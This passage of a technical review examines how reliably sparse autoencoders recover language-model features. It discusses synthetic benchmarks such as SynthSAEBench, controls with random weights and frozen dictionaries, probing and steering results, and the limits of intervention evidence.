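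In a second experiment, the feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost exclusively the most common ones. The recovered features account for a much larger share of activity, since the most common 9% of features produce 59% of all activations and the most common 43% produce nearly 99%. The remaining features are so rare that missing them hardly affects the reconstruction error, so training to reduce that error does little to recover them.

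TopK's success with equal frequencies is surprising because TopK always uses 20 active features, while the actual number varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK allows such variation but still failed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves training less room for alternative representations, but they did not test this. TopK's success does show that the data were varied enough to determine the features and that 3,200 latents were enough to represent them, so neither explains the failures.

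### Two rankings on one benchmark

Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench. The table shows explained variance and the mean cosine similarity between true features and their closest atoms.

| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | Mean best cosine, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Mean best cosine, k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
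| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka ranks last in this table but ranked first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's study, which did not test plain TopK. In this table, designs that reconstruct better generally recover more of the true features, whereas matching pursuit and Matryoshka showed the opposite pattern in the original study.

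The two studies probably used dictionaries of different sizes. If the mean best cosine covers all 16,384 features, as in Korznikov and colleagues' own experiment, 4,096 atoms could not reach 0.825. Each atom would have to match four features on average, and an atom equally close to four nearly orthogonal directions has a cosine of only about 0.5 with each. The training also differed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adapted some designs to the benchmark, for example by adding a loss that revives dead latents in each of the Matryoshka autoencoder's inner dictionaries, while Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their first experiment. A ranking of designs therefore reflects how each one was trained as much as the design itself.

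Korznikov and colleagues consider TopK's advantage an artifact of simplified data because it did not carry over to a language model. In that setting, partly random TopK autoencoders remained competitive with trained ones.

### Crowding, dictionary size and training

Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension because dictionaries for language models often have that many atoms per dimension. But this ratio is a poor measure of how closely features are packed. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest neighbour of a given direction has an absolute cosine of about 0.36 with it. With the same ratio in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, that cosine would be about 0.09.

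The number of active features also affects how hard recovery is. If k random features are active with strength 1 in d dimensions, their overlaps typically shift the inner product between the activation vector and any one atom by about √(k/d). This shift is 0.45 in Korznikov and colleagues' data and 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. For Gemma-2-2B it would be 0.29 if about 200 features are active, as the earlier tests of L0 suggested. At 0.45, about 40 inactive features have inner products above 1, which is the average for the 20 active features. At 0.21, an inactive feature almost never exceeds 1. Korznikov and colleagues' data are therefore probably harder than real activations in this respect, even though they contain no correlations or hierarchy.

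Crowding does not fully explain the results, since TopK found the right atoms in the most crowded case and autoencoders can fall short even with plenty of room. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the number of dimensions for synthetic data with 50 to 200 features, of which 3 to 10 were active. More dimensions helped both autoencoders and sparse coding that ran a separate search for each input. But the autoencoders levelled off far below sparse coding, even with enough dimensions for the theory to guarantee exact recovery of the codes from a known dictionary.

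Training can also stop at an incorrect dictionary that does not minimize the loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on data with nested features, such as "dog" and "labrador". He expected them to either recover the features or merge them, depending on the penalty, the dictionary size and how often the features were nested. None recovered the full dictionary or merged features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median best cosine was only 0.5 to 0.7, and the codes had about ten times as many active latents as the true ones. The runs covered only 10 of 165 planned combinations of settings, but they suggest that theorems about the lowest loss, including those on absorption, may not predict what a trained autoencoder does.

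A dictionary that is too small limits recovery even when the codes are perfect. In the blog post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin describes training only the atoms on SynthSAEBench, with the true activations as codes. With 4,096 atoms, the MCC was about 0.87. Hedging is a likely reason, since most features have no atom of their own.

Better training can raise the other scores. Chanin let Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, run experiments on the benchmark with occasional guidance. Its changes raised the best F1 score from 0.88 to 0.97, about the level of the supervised probes, and the MCC from 0.78 to 0.84, while keeping the dictionary at 4,096 latents. The changes included starting with a higher k and lowering it during training, sorting the Matryoshka latents by frequency, and adding one refinement step to the encoder. A commenter on the post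 reported an F1 score of 0.989 after switching off latents that contributed little to the reconstruction, which removed about a third of the active ones.

So the original gap between autoencoders and probes was not a fundamental limit. But these methods were developed on a single synthetic model, and Chanin suspects that some of the gains are specific to it. His results on language models were mixed.

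### When a stronger encoder helps

Nelson and colleagues' multistep encoder recovered nearly the same atoms and codes in every run on synthetic data, but matching pursuit did badly on SynthSAEBench. Both methods correct for overlaps between atoms, so the difference needs an explanation.

Dictionary size is a plausible cause. Nelson and colleagues used 4,096 latents for 4,096 features, so the true dictionary can reconstruct every vector almost perfectly, and a better encoder reveals its advantage over wrong dictionaries. In SynthSAEBench, 12,288 features have no latent of their own, so their contributions stay in the residual even when the atoms and coefficients are right. If the search has steps left, it fits this residual with whichever atoms overlap with it, and training then adjusts those atoms to fit it better. Hierarchy and correlation could also contribute, and no experiment has yet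 separated these causes.

Chanin's refinement step fits this explanation. After an ordinary BatchTopK encoding, the encoder computes the residual, passes it through the encoder matrix, adds 0.3 times the result to the pre-activations and selects the largest ones again. One step worked best. With more than three, explained variance rose but the latents tracked the true features less well. The correction at first removes false activations caused by overlap, but too much of it fits the rest of the residual. On language models, even one step with a weight of 0.3 seemed to break the autoencoder, and with smaller weights Chanin could not distinguish any effect from noise.

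### Which standard measures track recovery

For language models, researchers rely on indirect measures of recovery, many of them from a collection called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin tested three of these on SynthSAEBench, where he could compare them with true recovery:

- Sparse probing: train a classifier to predict a property from a few latents, and measure its accuracy.
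- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): switch off the latents that matter most to the classifier for one category, and check whether it loses more accuracy than the classifiers for related categories.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): train a classifier on data in which the target property always occurs with an unwanted one, switch off the latents associated with the unwanted property, and measure how much of the bias disappears.

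The comparison covered 35 trained autoencoders and several controls. One control was an oracle, with the true directions of the 4,096 most common features as atoms and their exact activations as codes. Others had random weights or shuffled atoms. The table shows rank correlations between each measure and MCC across the trained autoencoders, for tasks about features that the dictionaries had room for. The numbers in brackets show how many latents the classifier used or how many were switched off.

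| Measure | Fewest latents | More latents | Most latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked recovery best, but it cannot show which of two good dictionaries is better. With 16 latents, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 99%, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP scores were unrelated to recovery at the standard setting of 10 latents. SCR looks acceptable at the same setting, but the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. SCR's correlation with MCC also ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 across three variants of the synthetic data, though each variant had only five trained autoencoders.

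Automated interpretability and the RAVEL editing test need real text or a real language model, so Chanin could not compare them with true features. He instead checked how they respond to deliberate damage. When he shuffled the atoms of a Gemma Scope autoencoder, its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and TPP and SCR fell to almost zero. Automated interpretability stayed at 0.790 and sparse probing at about 0.86, because both use only the activations and so cannot detect a wrong atom.

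Small differences in these scores are also unreliable. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B with three seeds each. A different variant had the best SCR score at the standard setting for each seed. TPP scores with 50 or more latents fell during training. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, but it too gave the autoencoder with shuffled atoms the same score as the original, 0.881.

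## Evidence from real models

The last premise in inferring a network's features from an autoencoder is that the network's later computation depends on the recovered components. Tests on synthetic data cannot check this premise. The autoencoder could instead find regularities in the input text, or produce readable latents because of its design.

Suppose a network estimates shipping costs from product descriptions, and one of its layers represents only weight and volume. Pillows give the activation vector (1, 8), dumbbells (8, 1) and suitcases (6, 6). An autoencoder with three latents can reconstruct each vector with a single active latent, and a person could easily label the latents "pillow", "dumbbell" and "suitcase". Atoms for weight and volume would need two active latents per vector and a higher L1 norm, so the sparsity penalty favours the product atoms. However, the later layers use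 only weight and volume, so the latents describe the products rather than the variables the network uses to calculate cost.

### Networks with random weights

One way to test this objection is to train autoencoders on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several variants:

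- Randomised: Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance replaces each trained weight matrix. One version keeps the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), and another replaces those too.
- Untrained: the model has its original weights from before the first training step.
- Control: the weights are the trained ones, but every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so the same word never looks the same twice.

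A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder. To score each description, a language model read texts with some tokens marked and judged whether the latent fires on those tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomised variants overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the two variants was wider for smaller models. The trained and randomised variants also often had similar explained variance. Since only the control did badly, much of the readable structure seems to come from tokens having consistent vectors.

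Latents in the randomised models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract features. However, a wide range alone does not show abstraction, because the control's latents also fired on many different tokens.

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. Random layers may preserve sparse structure already in the input, as random compression did in Hillar and Sommer's experiment with image patches. Random layers may also make their outputs appear sparse even when the input is not. In a toy experiment, a small random network's outputs were almost equally easy to encode sparsely whether its input was sparse data or Gaussian noise.

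A high interpretability score is therefore not evidence that a latent reflects something the network learned. However, the experiments do not show that latents from trained networks lack learned content, and other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Agreement between training runs was much lower on a random GPT-2 than on a trained one, and Jacobians were sparser for trained transformers than for random ones.

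### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the atoms stay at their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
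- Soft-frozen decoder: the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

In the main comparison, which uses one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the baselines nearly match fully trained autoencoders. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained autoencoders, and 0.73 on causal editing with the RAVEL test, compared with 0.72. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72, where probing uses a single latent and chance is 0.5. The table lists the baselines separately for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160.

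| Variant | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

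The frozen decoder's good probing score is unsurprising because probing uses only the latent activations, and this baseline's encoder can still learn when each latent should fire. Its atoms also reflect some information about the data, since their random directions have the same covariance as real model activations. With uniformly random directions, the probing score on Gemma was 0.669.

The frozen encoder is a stricter control, since each latent responds to a random direction and only its threshold is learned. About 30% of its latents still had interpretability scores above 0.7. Among 73,728 random directions, some will correlate with broad categories such as a text's language or topic, so probing with the best latent gives large dictionaries higher scores even if they have learned little.

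The editing scores on Llama are weak evidence about any of the variants. RAVEL averages two scores, one for changing the intended attribute and one for leaving others alone. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. One JumpReLU autoencoder with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance on Llama and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The similar scores on Llama therefore suggest that none of the autoencoders edited well. On this layer of Gemma, where editing did work, the autoencoder with a frozen decoder scored far below the fully trained one.

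Korznikov and colleagues also tested the differences statistically, with three runs per setting. Fully trained autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Saying that the fully frozen baselines match trained autoencoders is therefore too strong. However, the differences in probing are small, which is still a problem for anyone using that score to show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

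### What a cosine of 0.8 leaves free

On Gemma, only the soft-frozen decoder matched a fully trained autoencoder at editing. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its atoms can represent the network's features only by luck. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the probability that a given direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with any of the 73,728 random starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

This calculation rules out a close match between an atom and a feature, but the atom can still learn a lot. An atom at the limit has the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is its random starting direction and u can be any direction at right angles to r. In so many dimensions, any given feature is almost at right angles to r, so the atom can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. The best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with it.

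An atom with a component of 0.6 along a feature can be enough for editing. Adding 5 times this atom to an activation vector adds 3 along the feature and 4 along a random direction. The random part typically overlaps with any other single feature by only 4/√2304 ≈ 0.08, so the intended feature changes far more than any other. The encoder is also trained without constraints, which helps explain the good interpretability scores.

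Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The table adds the largest possible learned component and, in the last row, the frozen decoder with uniformly random atoms.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
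| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

They emphasise that the probing and editing scores fall little between 0.80 and 0.95. But explained variance and editing scores fall most in the last step, when the atoms become fully frozen. Even a small learned component accounts for much of the performance. The soft-frozen baseline therefore shows that inaccurate atoms can still score well, but it does not show that random atoms would do as well as learned ones.

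### Detecting known concepts

If latents correspond to concepts that the network uses, a classifier based on a few latents should need fewer examples and rely less on accidental patterns than one based on the whole activation vector. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these classifiers with five standard types of classifier trained on the original activations of Gemma-2-9B.

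One team mainly tested whether latents are a useful addition to a researcher's existing tools. For each task, they chose the classifier that did best on validation data, once with latent-based classifiers among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, latent-based classifiers were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average test performance. Including them also brought no average improvement when there was very little training data or the classes were very unequal in size.

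Kantamneni and colleagues could not use validation data to choose a classifier when some training labels were wrong or when the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. They therefore compared one latent-based classifier directly with logistic regression on the activations, and logistic regression did better on average. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in test texts that were in a different language from the training texts. The eight selected latents included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects in scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant latent improved the result slightly.

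These results are stronger evidence about whether the dictionary is useful than about whether it is correct. With enough labels, logistic regression can find a feature's direction without the autoencoder, and it can also use information that the autoencoder's reconstruction loses. On SynthSAEBench, supervised probes beat autoencoders that had recovered many of the true features. The results with little data are harder to reconcile with a correct dictionary, because a latent that matched the concept should help most when data is scarce. For many of these tasks, the dictionary may not contain such a latent.

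### Steering

Steering means changing activations so that a model's output has a chosen property. It tests atoms more directly than probing does, because the result depends on how later layers respond. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in two Gemma-2 models, using sets of 500 concepts taken from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. Detection scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy.

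| Method | Detection | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (finetuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means uses the average activation vector of texts with the concept minus the average of texts without it. Like the linear probe, it needs labelled examples.

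Choosing latents with labelled examples closed most of the gap in detection, so much of the problem was that the published descriptions were wrong or too narrow. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the descriptions for the poor results. But choosing latents this way did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and had the lowest steering score in the table, so a direction that detects a concept does not necessarily change the output as intended.

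Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled latents using the tags people had given to Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag, and chose a steering strength for each. On Gemma-2-9B, the latents for several forums steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Because the method selects concepts for which it has found a good latent, the results show that some latents steer well, but not that any given concept has such a latent.

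They had filtered out latents with little effect on the output, but steering was only slightly worse without this filter. So latents chosen only for when they fire mostly had the effect expected from their labels. This is good evidence for the last premise, that later layers respond to these directions in a way that fits the labels.

### Discovering unknown concepts

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on practical tasks and announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results all concern known concepts. In probing and steering, the researcher names a concept in advance, and good alternatives exist. They argue that dictionaries are most useful when the researcher does not know which concept to look for.

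In a study of news headlines, researchers trained an autoencoder on text embeddings of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted reader engagement, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models, prompting a language model, or using the embeddings directly, and people rated its hypotheses more helpful. Other studies compared models, and one found that a larger OLMo2 model was better than a smaller one at using archaic spellings in historical texts.

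Other work examined how a language model produces its answers. After writing a line of verse that ended in "grab it", the model had active latents for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", the word that would end the next line. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes in advance, and interventions supported this. When the model added 36 and 59, one active latent stood for a final digit of 5 and another for adding a number near 40 to one near 50.

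Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that errors matter less in discovery than in detection. Once researchers have used an autoencoder to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract readers, they can label which headlines are about protests and test the hypothesis without the latent.

For the same reason, the headline study does not support the last premise. Its claim is about headlines and readers, so it could be true even if the embedding model did not use the concept. The rhyming example, by contrast, concerns the model's own computation, and the important evidence there comes from the interventions. The headline study also had no frozen dictionary for comparison, so it does not show how much the learned atoms contributed.

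### What an intervention can show

To intervene on a latent, researchers change the code from z to z′ and add the difference to the original activation vector:

x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

This keeps the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Replacing x with the decoded code Dz′ + b would also remove that part, mixing the effect of the edit with that of the reconstruction error. If the output changes as predicted, and edits of the same size in other directions do not have this effect, then the model is sensitive to the atom's direction, which no measure based on activations alone can show.

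Changing a model's output by intervening along a direction does not show that the model normally uses that direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. In a simple version, an activation vector has two entries. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but it does not affect later computation. The second can affect the output but is always 0 on normal inputs. The model computes its answer from other activations.

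The atom v = (0.71, 0.71) has an inner product with the activation vector of 0.71 when the concept is present and −0.71 when it is absent, so it detects the concept perfectly. To insert the concept into an input that lacks it, we raise the inner product from −0.71 to 0.71 by adding 1.41v = (1, 1). This changes the vector from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which activates the second entry and changes the output. The atom passes both the detection test and the intervention test, but the concept affects the output only because of the intervention.

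Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a latent is unused. If two routes carry the same information, switching off a latent on one of them may change nothing, even though the model normally uses both.

A successful intervention also does not establish that the atom is a single feature. The merged labrador atom contains the dog direction, so adding it would change the output for both concepts. The soft-frozen atoms supported edits even though most of their length was random. RAVEL also learns which latents to transfer between inputs, so an edit may work because of the combined effect of many latents.

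Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend controls such as using naturally occurring values instead of extreme ones, checking the effects on unrelated outputs, and testing other routes that could explain the result. A claim about a mechanism also needs tests of the later components that supposedly depend on the latent. The evidence that Gemma-2-2B's "short" latent had absorbed the "starts with S" feature is comparatively strong by this standard, because it shows which part of the atom mattered.

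### Practice in late 2026

The October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers 138 studies of sparse autoencoders for language. It distinguishes between recovering features, describing them, explaining the model's computation and being useful for a task, and it treats success at one as insufficient evidence of success at the others. Whether latents are useful depends on the task and on what they are compared with. For example, one method removes information about a text's language from embeddings to improve search across languages, while another strengthens that information to control the output language.

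Simple methods remain hard to beat when the target is known. In a test of control over the output language of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, difference in means scored 84.5 out of 100 when applied to the activations and 42.3 when applied to an autoencoder's latents. The two versions edited different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. Results on classification conflict partly because studies use different baselines. The apparent advantage of latents combined across tokens over the original activations shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues let the classifiers on those activations learn how to combine tokens.

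In their survey of the wider field, Barez and colleagues distinguish "pragmatic" research, aimed at particular safety tasks, from "ambitious" research, which seeks a complete understanding of how models work. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one risk of relying on interpretability for safety. They also cover methods that explain a model's internal representations in natural language. A plausible description of an activation vector, like a readable latent, does not show that the network uses what it describes.
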